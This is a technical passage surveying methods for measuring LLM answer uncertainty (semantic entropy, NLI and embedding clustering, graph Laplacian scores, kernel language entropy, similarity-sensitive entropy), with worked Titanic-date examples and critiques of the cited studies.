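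They also shuffled the order of the sampled programs ten times for 100 problems per setting. AUROC typically varied over a range of 2 to 4 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between competing methods, yet they concluded that the clustering was not sensitive to order.

The same experiments include a result in favour of grading. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the NLI model's probabilities that each sampled program did not contradict the original one. This graded score reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, although clusters from the same NLI model were mostly close to useless. The probabilities evidently contained some information about the programs that was lost when they were converted to yes-or-no decisions. The share of samples that the new judge classified as equivalent to the original did better than the graded score in 12 of 15 combinations of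 model and language. However, this compares yes-or-no decisions from a good judge with a graded score from a poor one. A graded score from the good judge would be a fairer comparison, but the study did not include one.

For short factual answers, exact match may work better than bidirectional entailment, even though entailment should recognise paraphrases that exact match misses. Chejarla normally clustered answers by exact match after lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. When he used entailment instead on two sets of trivia and search questions, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement. For discrete semantic entropy with five samples, it fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

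In an audit of 200 randomly chosen pairs that the entailment model had merged, 175 merges were acceptable, such as "yale" and "yale university", 9 were debatable and 16, or 8%, were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits. One person did all the labelling, and Chejarla used a small entailment model because a larger one was too slow for nearly 300,000 pairs. He did not test whether the wrong merges caused the drop in AUROC. The result suggests that an entailment model can do more harm than good when answers are only a word or two long. It doesn't show that exact match is a good test of meaning, since exact match would separate "1912" from "April 1912".

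Exact match would fail on longer answers, because hardly any two have the same wording. Other researchers also want a better test, but they train a model specifically for it. For example, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* trains an encoder to detect factual equivalence.

### Hard clusters from embeddings

Raveendran and colleagues keep the clusters and the entropy formula but drop the NLI model. They turn each answer, together with its question, into a vector and group the vectors with K-medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the actual answers. This answer, the medoid, has the smallest total distance to the other members of its cluster, and a person can read it to see what the cluster means.

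The algorithm takes the number of clusters as an input, so the method tries every number from two up to one fewer than the number of answers. It rejects any grouping in which a cluster is too spread out and computes the Davies–Bouldin index for the rest. The index uses a ratio for each pair of clusters, which is the sum of their internal spreads divided by the distance between them. It averages the highest ratio for each cluster, so low values mean tight clusters that are far apart. The method stops adding clusters once the index improves much less than it did at the previous step. If that never happens, it picks the number with the lowest index.

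This search never considers a single cluster, and the method uses one only if all the vectors are practically identical. That is fine when a model repeats "Paris" ten times. But if the model gives ten different paraphrases of the same correct answer, the procedure has to wrongly split them into at least two clusters.

In tests with four older models on five datasets, the method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations. Its average lead over ordinary semantic entropy was only about half a point, and the difference in every combination was within the reported spread of 2 to 4 points. Its settings were also tuned on labelled answers for each model and dataset, which could explain the lead. The results support the more modest claim that embeddings can replace an NLI model here without much loss.

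Both kinds of hard clustering did better than kernel language entropy in these tests, with an average AUROC about 2.5 points higher for the embedding clusters and 2 points higher for semantic entropy. This conflicts with the ranking in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, where kernel language entropy shared the top place and semantic entropy was in the bottom group. Answer length may explain the conflict. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers that were as brief as possible, while models in the other paper were asked for a complete sentence, which has more details that could lead a strict test to separate answers. The models and datasets also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

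Being able to read the groups is an advantage of clusters in general. Readers can list the members of clusters from an NLI model too. Raveendran and colleagues describe their own clusters as easier to inspect because anyone can look up the distances between answers, but a reader can't tell from a distance of 0.2 why the embedding model put two answers that far apart.

### Answers that are partly the same

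Better estimates and better tests both assume that two answers either mean the same or don't. But longer answers often share only part of their content. The earlier question with three optional true details has eight equally likely versions of the correct answer. If ten samples form six clusters of sizes 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the uncorrected score is 1.70. The Good–Turing estimate is 8.6 meanings, close to the actual eight, and the Chao–Shen correction raises the score to 2.15, close to the true entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08.

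In this example, the equivalence test makes no mistakes and the estimate is nearly perfect, yet the score is about three times as high as for a model evenly split between two incompatible years. The correction makes the problem worse, because the uncorrected score was too low and so was less misleading.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* includes 131 short questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name one of Beethoven's hundreds of pieces. A model that names a different piece each time gets a high uncertainty score even if every answer is correct. The paper acknowledges that these methods measure how varied the meanings are, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. Grading by similarity would not obviously help, since two correct answers may have little in common.

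Defenders of discrete meanings can reply that long answers should first be split into single claims. "The Titanic sank in April 1912 after hitting an iceberg" contains a year, a month and a cause, each of which is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues split generated biographies this way. Extracting and checking the claims requires extra model calls, and a mistake at either step affects the result. The judgement also stays yes-or-no only for single claims. If two answers share three of their four claims, any score for the whole answers has to reflect that partial overlap, most naturally as a number between 0 and 1.

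## Treating the answers as a graph or a kernel

Comparing ten answers by degree of similarity gives 45 pairwise scores. One group of methods keeps all the scores and computes uncertainty from the structure of the whole set. These methods treat the answers as a graph, in which each answer is a node and the weight of the edge between two nodes grows with their similarity. Liang and colleagues call such a graph the direct successor to clustering. Hard clusters are a special case, in which every edge weighs 0 or 1 and no edge runs between groups. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, list the graph methods under semantic clustering, although these methods don't have to assign any answer to a cluster.

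### Three scores from one graph

Lin and colleagues run an NLI model on each pair of answers in both directions and use the average of the two entailment probabilities as the edge weight. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to "April 1912" entailing "1912" and a probability of 0 to the reverse, the edge weight is 0.5.

They also tried one minus the probability of contradiction, which worked less well. One test question asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the model's answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Bad answers like these don't necessarily contradict each other, so the contradiction-based graph indicated low uncertainty. The entailment-based graph indicated high uncertainty because the answers did not support each other.

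For the Titanic answers, suppose that "1912" and "April 1912" have a similarity of 0.8 and that "1913" has a similarity of 0 to both. An answer's degree $d_j$ is the sum of its similarities to all the answers, including itself. Each "1912" has a degree of 5 + 4 × 0.8 = 8.2, each "April 1912" has 4 + 5 × 0.8 = 8, and "1913" has 1.

The first score is a continuous count of meanings. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that combines the similarities $W$ with the degrees, which stand on the diagonal of a matrix $D$:

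$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

A matrix like this has as many eigenvalues as there are answers. By a standard theorem, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph. With clean yes-or-no clusters, that is the number of clusters. With NLI probabilities, almost every pair has some similarity above zero, so the whole graph is usually one piece and the literal count is 1. Groups that are nearly separate still produce eigenvalues close to zero, however, so Lin and colleagues give each eigenvalue partial credit:

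$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_k \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the count, an eigenvalue of 0.3 adds 0.7, and anything from 1 upwards adds nothing.

The sum has a simpler form if $W$ has no negative eigenvalues and every answer has similarity 1 to itself. It then equals $\sum_j 1/d_j$. Each of nine identical answers contributes 1/9, so together they count as one meaning. For the Titanic answers the sum is

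$$\frac{5}{8.2} + \frac{4}{8} + \frac{1}{1} \approx 2.11$$

This is slightly more than the two clusters that the looser test gives and well below the three that the strict test gives. If "1913" had a similarity of 0.01 to the other answers, the number of separate pieces would fall from 2 to 1, but the eigenvalue sum would fall only to 2.03.

Lin and colleagues show the sum for two trivia questions with ten answers each. The answers about which group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters played in had between two and three meanings, and the sum was slightly above 2. The answers about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death varied more, and the sum was almost 6. The sum is also the graded count that shared the top rank in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

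Like the number of clusters, the eigenvalue sum takes little account of how common each meaning is. The second score, based on degrees, does depend on this:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (m - d_j)$$

The score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of the $m$ answers, including each answer paired with itself. It is 0.26 for the Titanic answers and 0.5 for an even split between two incompatible years.

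The third score, eccentricity, measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. The NLI model supplies only pairwise similarities, so Lin and colleagues take the $k$ eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues and use each answer's entries in them as its coordinates. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the centre. With two eigenvectors, every "1912" and "April 1912" lies about 0.1 from the centre and "1913" lies 0.95 away, so the score is 1.00. For $k$ clean clusters and $k$ eigenvectors, the score is always $\sqrt{k-1}$, so it also depends on the number of meanings and not on their shares.

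Unlike semantic entropy, degrees and distances from the centre also give each answer a confidence score. Dividing each degree by ten gives 0.82 for "1912", 0.80 for "April 1912" and 0.10 for "1913", which makes the outlier easy to spot. But these scores favour the majority. If the model had given the wrong year nine times and the right one once, the right answer would score 0.10. Lin and colleagues also concede that the raw values are hard to interpret and need calibration before they can be used as probabilities that an answer is correct.

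Agnimo and colleagues divide graph scores into those that use eigenvalues or eigenvectors and those that use degrees or plain averages. The difference can be smaller than it sounds, because the eigenvalue sum often reduces to a formula in the degrees. This may be one reason Lin and colleagues found that their three scores performed similarly. *SeSE* (2025) differs more from these scores. It arranges the answers in a tree of broad groups that divide into narrower ones, and chooses the tree that minimises structural entropy.

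### The entropy of a similarity matrix

The eigenvalue sum is a count, not an entropy. Nikitin and colleagues wanted an entropy that takes similarity into account, and their method, kernel language entropy, gets it from the eigenvalues of a kernel. A kernel is a symmetric similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues. They scale it to unit trace, meaning that its diagonal entries sum to 1. The eigenvalues then also sum to 1 and, since none is negative, they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

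$$VNE(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems that may be in one of several overlapping states. By analogy, Nikitin and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of pure meanings.

For two answers with similarity $s$, dividing the similarity matrix by 2 gives it unit trace and eigenvalues $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

- If $s$ is 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 0.693, as for two separate clusters.
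- If $s$ is 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.562.
- If $s$ is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325.
- If $s$ is 1, they are 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0.

The entropy does not fall in proportion to similarity. Two answers that are halfway to identical still have 81% of the maximum entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that this approach can reproduce semantic entropy exactly. Take any set of clusters, with $m_i$ answers and probability $p_i$ in cluster $C_i$. Order the answers by cluster and construct a matrix with one square block per cluster and zeros everywhere else. Every entry in the block for $C_i$ is $p_i/m_i$. The rest of the proof is short:

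1. An $m_i \times m_i$ matrix of ones has one eigenvalue equal to $m_i$, and its others are zero. The block for $C_i$ therefore has one eigenvalue equal to $p_i$, and its others are zero.
2. The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks, so the whole matrix has the eigenvalues $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and some zeros.
3. None of them is negative and they sum to 1, so the matrix is a valid kernel with unit trace.
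4. Its von Neumann entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is the semantic entropy of the clusters.

For discrete semantic entropy, $p_i$ is $m_i/n$ for $n$ sampled answers, so every entry in every block is $1/n$, and the kernel is the yes-or-no similarity matrix divided by $n$. Bach's *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (2022) states the general principle that kernel entropy equals ordinary entropy if the similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others.

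The same calculation works with graded similarities. With 0.8 between "1912" and "April 1912" and 0 to "1913", the similarity matrix divided by ten has three eigenvalues above zero, 0.811, 0.089 and 0.1. The score is

$$-(0.811 \ln 0.811 + 0.089 \ln 0.089 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.615$$

This lies between the 0.325 of the looser test and the 0.943 of the strict one. It is also below the 0.693 of an even split between two incompatible years, so the two questions are now in the right order:

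| Score | Titanic, looser test | Titanic, graded | Titanic, strict test | Two incompatible years, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue sum | 2 | 2.11 | 3 | 2 |
| Degree score | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.325 | 0.615 | 0.943 | 0.693 |

The size of this improvement depends on giving incompatible years a similarity of 0. If the comparison function gave them 0.5 because the texts look alike, the even split would fall to 0.562 and the Titanic question to 0.546, leaving almost no gap.

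The theorem shows that kernel language entropy is more general than semantic entropy, but not that it is more accurate. It proves that some kernel reproduces semantic entropy, but building that kernel requires the finished clusters, including any errors in them. Other kernels can be much worse. For example, a kernel that gives every pair of answers a similarity of 1 always produces a score of zero. Nikitin and colleagues report that their kernels usually detect errors better than semantic entropy does, but this is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the theorem.

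### How kernel language entropy builds its kernel

Not every table of similarities is a kernel. Suppose the answers are "1912", "April 1912" and "June 1912", and the year has a similarity of 0.8 to both months while the months have a similarity of 0 to each other. One eigenvalue of the matrix is then −0.13, and the entropy formula is undefined for negative eigenvalues. This happens because the similarities aren't transitive, which is also why greedy clusters depend on the order of the answers.

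One way around this is to use a similarity function that always produces a kernel. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) does this with embeddings scaled to length 1. It computes $\exp(-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2)$ for each pair of vectors $a$ and $b$, divides the matrix by the number of answers and takes the von Neumann entropy without building a graph. $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The paper uses $\gamma = 1$, but notes that earlier work used 100 for one set of experiments. Two answers whose vectors have a cosine of 0.9 get a similarity of 0.82 when $\gamma = 1$ and practically zero when $\gamma = 100$.

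Nikitin and colleagues instead use the similarities as edge weights and derive a kernel from the graph. Their default procedure has six steps:

1. An NLI model labels every pair of answers in both directions.
2. Entailment counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The edge weight $W_{ij}$ is the sum of the values for the two directions.
3. The Laplacian is $L = D - W$, this time without the division by degrees that Lin and colleagues use.
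4. The heat kernel is the matrix exponential $K = e^{-tL}$, with $t = 0.3$.
5. Dividing each entry $K_{ij}$ by $n\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$ gives every diagonal entry the value $1/n$, and so gives the kernel unit trace.
6. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the scaled kernel.

In the heat kernel, $K_{ij}$ is the amount of heat at answer $j$ after time $t$ if one unit starts at answer $i$ and flows along the graph's edges, faster along heavier ones. Two answers count as similar if heat passes easily between them, directly or through other answers. For any symmetric edge weights, all the eigenvalues of $e^{-tL}$ are positive, so the three dates no longer cause a problem.

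The default weights are less finely graded than "semantic similarity" suggests. Step 2 uses only the most probable label, so each direction gets 1, 0.5 or 0, and an edge has five possible weights, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For example, "1912" and "April 1912" get 1.5, because one direction is entailment and the other is neutral. As in hard clustering, an entailment probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. But a change in one label has less effect than in hard clustering, because it usually moves an edge by 0.5 instead of merging or separating two clusters.

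The sum also loses some information. Two neutral labels give a weight of 1, and so does entailment in one direction with contradiction in the other. The second combination makes no logical sense for ordinary answers, but a classifier can produce it.

Nikitin and colleagues also tried the NLI model's probabilities instead of the rounded labels. In their comparison of designs, the heat kernel with rounded labels did best overall, so their results don't suggest that rounding hurts. The method's implementation in LM-Polygraph, a software library of uncertainty estimators, could accept either probabilities or rounded labels. In the library's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy*, the neutral value is what remains after subtracting entailment and contradiction.

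Nikitin and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat who introduced the geological principle of uniformitarianism. The sampled answers correctly named James Hutton, but some added that he was Scottish, was a physician or published in 1785. Semantic entropy was high because the strict test found only two of the answers equivalent. In the graph, entailment in one direction still linked most of the others, so kernel language entropy was lower. They picked this example from questions on which the two methods' rankings differed widely, so it shows how the graph can help but not how often it does.

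Their variations include the Matérn kernel, $(2\nu/\kappa^2 \, I + L)^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ and $\kappa$ both default to 1. As $\nu$ grows, its scaled eigenvalues approach those of the heat kernel. Another variation averages the heat kernel with the block-diagonal kernel from the proof, which reintroduces the token probabilities. They recommend including those probabilities for models that have not been instruction-tuned.

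A version called KLE-c first clusters the answers and then builds a graph of the clusters. This makes the matrix smaller and easier to read, but it keeps any clustering errors. Another drawback is that, if the heat kernel is used alone, step 5 gives every cluster the same diagonal entry, whatever its size. With the strict Titanic clusters, "1913" counts for a third of the kernel although it is only one answer in ten, and it accounts for nearly all of the score of 0.637. Nikitin and colleagues also tested combining this kernel with the one from the proof, which would restore the cluster probabilities.

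### Identical answers can score above zero

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same. Kernel language entropy with the default heat kernel is not. Suppose a model gives $n$ identical answers, so that the classifier finds entailment everywhere and every edge weighs 2. The Laplacian then has one eigenvalue equal to 0 and $n-1$ equal to $2n$. After time $t$, the heat kernel's eigenvalues are 1 and, $n-1$ times, $q = e^{-2nt}$. Scaling to unit trace divides them all by their sum, so they become

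$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{q}{1+(n-1)q} \;\; (n-1 \text{ times})$$

With two answers and $t = 0.3$, $q$ is $e^{-1.2}$, or 0.301, which gives eigenvalues of 0.769 and 0.231 and a score of about 0.54. With ten answers, $q$ is $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, and the score is about 0.15. The default Matérn kernel gives ten identical answers a score of 1.68, not far below the maximum of 2.30.

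Nikitin and colleagues state that the entropy is zero if a model outputs a single answer. That holds for a kernel with one entry, or for KLE-c when all the answers fall into one cluster. It doesn't hold for ten copies of one answer, because the heat has not quite spread evenly among them at $t = 0.3$.

This does not harm a ranking if every question has the same number of samples, since 0.15 is still the lowest score that ten answers can get. If the number of samples varies, a question with two identical answers would score higher than one with ten identical answers, although the answers agree completely in both cases. By default, LM-Polygraph divides the score by its maximum, $\ln n$, which widens the gap. The two identical answers then score 0.78 and the ten score 0.07.

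### Choosing the diffusion time

The diffusion time $t$ determines which differences between answers affect the score. At $t = 0$ no heat has moved, so the scaled kernel has $1/n$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every question gets the maximum score. As $t$ grows, heat spreads evenly through each connected piece of the graph, and the score approaches the discrete entropy with each piece counted as one cluster. For the Titanic answers, "1912" and "April 1912" form one piece and "1913" another, so the limit is 0.325, the same as under the looser test.

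With the default weights, the formulas give these scores for different sets of ten answers:

| Ten answers | Strict discrete semantic entropy | $t = 0.03$ | $t = 0.3$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 2.281 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Each adds a detail to the one before | 2.303 | 2.291 | 0.504 | 0.000 |
| Titanic | 0.943 | 2.290 | 0.695 | 0.325 |
| All different, every pair neutral | 2.303 | 2.298 | 1.299 | 0.004 |
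| Two incompatible years, 5 and 5 | 0.693 | 2.295 | 1.373 | 0.695 |
| All contradict each other | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

At 0.03 the scores are almost equal. At 1, ten unrelated answers score practically the same as ten identical ones, because even neutral pairs are joined by an edge and heat has had time to cross it. At 0.3 the scores are well spread. Ten answers that differ only in detail score 0.504 and ten contradictory ones score 2.303, although strict semantic entropy gives both sets the maximum score. The Titanic question also scores well below the evenly split one.

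The row for neutral pairs is harder to judge because its score of 1.299 could come from ten partial but correct answers to a broad question, or from ten irrelevant remarks like those about the plague in Athens. Either way, the score is lower than the one for an even split between two incompatible years.

Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ using entropy convergence plots. For each value of $t$, they start with a fixed number of nodes and no edges, where the entropy is at its maximum. They then add edges one at a time, either at random or by completing the connections of one node after another, and plot the entropy against the number of edges. If $t$ is too large, the entropy drops to zero while many edges are still missing, so the score can't distinguish partial from complete agreement. They exclude such values and pick one of the rest at random or from prior knowledge.

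This requires no answers labelled right or wrong. Tuning the settings on labelled answers instead, usually 100 per dataset, left the ranking of the methods much the same. The plots rule out unsuitable values of $t$ but don't identify a best one.

A suitable $t$ also depends on the size of the graph and the scale of its weights. In a graph where every edge has the same weight $w$, the result depends on the product $t \times n \times w$. Ten neutral answers score 1.299 at $t = 0.3$, while twenty score 0.316, so the model appears more certain only because it was sampled more often. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), which applies the heat kernel to alternative tokens, describes the entropy of a fully connected graph as close to zero for any non-negligible diffusion time. With ten nodes and edge weights of 1, this is true at $t = 1$ but not at $t = 0.3$.

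Replacing the comparison function can change the scale of the edge weights, which also affects the uncertainty score. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) takes the edge weights from embeddings and keeps $t$ at 0.3 to isolate the effect of the new graph. But its weights go up to 1 instead of 2, so heat spreads half as fast between identical answers. Ten identical answers therefore score 1.299 instead of 0.153, and the comparison mixes the effect of the new similarities with the effect of the smaller scale.

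### Contradictions that the graph softens

Unlike greedy clustering, kernel language entropy gives the same score whatever the order of the answers. But it only partly solves the problem behind the order effect, because a vague answer can still make two contradictory answers similar. In the earlier example, the model says "1912" five times, "April 1912" four times and "June 1912" once. The edge between April and June has weight 0 because they contradict each other, but both have edges of weight 1.5 to all five "1912" answers. Heat flows from April to June through those answers. At $t = 0.3$ the heat kernel, scaled so that every answer has similarity 1 to itself, gives the two months a similarity of 0.55.

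A longer diffusion time makes this worse. Eventually the three dates count as one answer and the score falls to zero, as it would if all answers linked by a chain of matches were put in one cluster. Choosing the diffusion time is therefore a trade-off, because heat must pass between related answers for them to count as similar, but it also passes between incompatible answers that both agree with a vaguer one.

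Adding the two directions together also hides which answer is more specific. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the directions separate, so the edge from "April 1912" to "1912" can have a different weight from the reverse edge. Because an ordinary Laplacian needs symmetric weights, the paper uses a random-walk Laplacian, which divides each answer's outgoing weights by their total. The score is based on how far this Laplacian's eigenvalues are from 1.

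*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) separates implication from contradiction, whereas a single similarity score has to put both on one scale. It first clusters equivalent answers and then builds an implication graph and an incompatibility graph of the clusters. "April 1912" and "1912" would have an edge in the implication graph, while "1913" would have edges to both in the incompatibility graph. The paper computes an entropy over groups of answers connected by implication. It also measures how widespread the incompatibilities are, for example by the share of possible edges present in the incompatibility graph.

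## Scores computed directly from pairwise similarity

Kernel language entropy needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and builds a graph to get one. Simpler methods use the table of similarities directly. They average each answer's similarity to the whole sample, and the lower that average is, the more the answer adds to the uncertainty score.

### An entropy from ecology

The basic score of this kind is similarity-sensitive entropy, which Ricotta and Szeidl proposed in 2006 as a measure of biodiversity. The usual biodiversity indices have a problem much like the one with hard clusters. Leinster and Cobbold point out in *Measuring diversity* (2012) that these indices assume different species have nothing in common, so six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six very different species.

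For sampled answers, let $p_i$ be the share of answer $i$ and $Z_{ij}$ the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$, with $Z_{ii} = 1$. The expected similarity between answer $i$ and a randomly drawn answer is

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j$$

Leinster and Cobbold call this the ordinariness of $i$. Similarity-sensitive entropy is the usual entropy formula with ordinariness in place of probability inside the logarithm:

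$$H_Z(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln (Zp)_i$$

Take the Titanic answers again, with a similarity of 0.8 between "1912" and "April 1912" and 0 between "1913" and the rest. Each answer's ordinariness is then its degree in the graph divided by ten, and the score is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.82 + 0.4 \ln 0.80 + 0.1 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.419$$

This score, like the von Neumann entropy of the same matrix (0.615), lies between the scores from the looser and the strict test and below the 0.693 for an even split between two incompatible years. But partial similarity lowers this score much faster than it lowers von Neumann entropy. For two equally common answers with similarity $s$, the formula reduces to $\ln \frac{2}{1+s}$. At $s = 0.5$, the score is 0.288, or 42% of the maximum, compared with 81% for von Neumann entropy.

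The formula is not specific to species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes measures of this kind as almost completely neutral about what similarity means, and its examples include shared genes and shared traits. *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* (Miller, 2026) sets out the properties that hold whatever the similarities are. The score never exceeds ordinary entropy, and raising a similarity never increases it. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the 1s sort the outcomes into separate groups, the score equals the ordinary entropy of the groups, so discrete semantic entropy is a special case.

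The matrix does not have to be a kernel, so the three dates that gave a negative eigenvalue can still be scored. Leinster and Cobbold don't require the matrix to be symmetric either, so "April 1912" could count as more similar to "1912" than "1912" is to "April 1912". For five answers of "1912", four of "April 1912" and one of "June 1912", with a similarity of 0.8 between the year and each month and 0 between the months, the score is 0.211. Unlike the score from greedy clustering, it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. April and June also keep their similarity of 0, because the formula compares them directly and not through the vaguer answer.

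Adding vague answers can lower the score even when the specific answers contradict each other. If a model says "April 1912" five times and "June 1912" five times, the score is 0.693. If it then answers "1912" ten times, the score for all twenty answers is 0.268, which is lower than the average of the two batches' separate scores, 0.347. With ordinary entropy, a pooled sample always has at least the average entropy of its parts. Miller notes that similarity-sensitive entropy doesn't always have this property, so learning something relevant can raise the expected uncertainty.

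### How much a rare answer counts

Leinster and Cobbold define a whole family of measures, with a parameter $q$ that controls how much rare species count:

$${}^qD^Z(p) = \left( \sum_i p_i\, (Zp)_i^{\,q-1} \right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but its limit there is $e^{H_Z}$. Every member of the family is an effective number, so a value of 1.52 means the answers are as diverse as 1.52 equally frequent, completely dissimilar answers.

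| $q$ | Formula | Titanic | Two incompatible years, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sum_i p_i / (Zp)_i$ | 2.11 | 2 |
| 1 | $e^{H_Z}$ | 1.52 | 2 |
| 2 | $1 / \sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j$ | 1.35 | 2 |
| $\infty$ | $1 / \max_i (Zp)_i$ | 1.22 | 2 |

Two of these rows are graph scores in another form. With equal weight on each sampled answer, $p_i/(Zp)_i$ is one over the answer's degree. The value at $q = 0$ is therefore the eigenvalue sum that Lin and colleagues use, provided the similarity matrix is a kernel. The value at $q = 2$ is $1/(1-0.26)$, where 0.26 is the degree score. Similarity-sensitive entropy lies between the two. The single "1913" answer adds 1 to the count at $q = 0$, which is why the Titanic question scores above the evenly split question only in that row.

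### Similar translations

In *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, Cheng and Vlachos (2024) applied the ecologists' formula to language models. A sentence usually has many correct translations, so entropy over strings again mixes variation in wording with variation in meaning. Cheng and Vlachos sampled 128 translations of each sentence, turned them into embeddings and used the cosine between embeddings as the similarity, setting negative values to 0.

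Their first estimator compares each translation only with the others, because a translation always appears in its own sample and comparing it with itself would inflate its average similarity. This estimator can become infinite when the sample is small and some similarities are exactly 0. For example, "1913" has an average similarity of 0 to the other nine Titanic answers, and $-\ln 0$ is infinite. Their second estimator adds each translation back in with the probability that the model assigns to it. The figure of 0.419 instead comes from comparing each answer with all ten, including itself, and giving each a probability of 1/10, so no answer can contribute more than $\ln 10$ before weighting.

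Cheng and Vlachos also found that cosines between translations of the same sentence were often above 0.8, which leaves little room to tell sentences apart. They therefore raised each cosine to the power $e^{\alpha}$ and chose $\alpha$ on a validation set. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and the quality of the model's chosen translation, as estimated by another program:

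| Translation | Entropy over strings | Similarity-sensitive, cosine unchanged | Similarity-sensitive, tuned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.371 | 0.304 | 0.487 |
| Estonian to English | 0.369 | 0.543 | 0.655 |
| Nepali to English | 0.567 | 0.562 | 0.676 |

Untuned cosine similarity helped only for Estonian, where average entropy per token did almost as well, at 0.535. The tuned version was clearly better everywhere.

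The tuned powers, $e^\alpha$, are surprisingly large. The chosen values of $\alpha$ were 6, 5 and 6, and even $e^5$ is about 148. Raised to that power, a cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.23 and a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.0005. The tuned similarity is therefore close to a very strict yes-or-no test, except that it falls gradually for cosines just below 1. The benefit probably came from treating near-identical translations as the same rather than from giving partial credit to loosely related ones.

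In a second task, Cheng and Vlachos predicted how well a translation would reproduce the names in the original sentence. A similarity function that compared only names worked best, so the right similarity function depends on which errors matter.

### Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy

Nguyen and colleagues want a measure that reflects the distances between clusters and also the spread of the answers within each one. Their score, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, borrows an idea from methods that estimate entropy from the distances between neighbouring points. For $n$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a similarity function $f$, it is

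$$SNNE = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left( \frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau} \right)$$

The function $f$ can be word overlap, an NLI probability or the cosine of two embeddings. The temperature $\tau$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, controls how strongly the closest neighbours dominate the inner sum.

Where token probabilities are available, a second version replaces the factor $1/n$ with each answer's probability $\bar P(a_i)$, adjusted for length and rescaled as in semantic entropy:

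$$WSNNE = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar P(a_i) \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left( \frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau} \right)$$

The probabilities appear only outside the logarithm, so a likely answer has more influence on the average than an unlikely one, but no more effect on the logarithms for similar answers.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a suitable $f$ recovers discrete semantic entropy. Let $f$ be $-\tau \ln n$ for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity otherwise. The exponential is then $1/n$ within a cluster and 0 between clusters. For an answer in a cluster of size $m$, the inner sum is $m/n$, the cluster's share of the answers, and averaging $-\ln(m/n)$ over all answers gives discrete semantic entropy. If $f$ is instead $\tau \ln \bar P(a_j)$ within clusters, the weighted version becomes semantic entropy with token probabilities. These are limiting cases that no one would use in practice,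 where $f$ usually lies between 0 and 1.

The formula is similarity-sensitive entropy in a different notation. If each answer has a share of $1/n$ and $Z_{ij} = \exp(f(a_i,a_j)/\tau)$, then

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \ln \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_j Z_{ij} \right) = SNNE + \ln n$$

Here the similarity of an answer to itself is $e^{1/\tau}$ when $f = 1$, but the ecologists' formula requires it to be 1. Dividing every similarity by $e^{1/\tau}$ fixes this:

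$$Z_{ij} = \exp\!\left( -\frac{1 - f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau} \right), \qquad H_Z = SNNE + \ln n + \frac{1}{\tau}$$

If every question has the same number of samples and the same $\tau$, the two added terms are constant and don't affect the ranking. The conversion from $f$ to $Z$ has the form $e^{-ud}$, which Leinster and Cobbold suggest as the simplest way to turn a distance $d$ into a similarity, with $d = 1 - f$ and $u = 1/\tau$.

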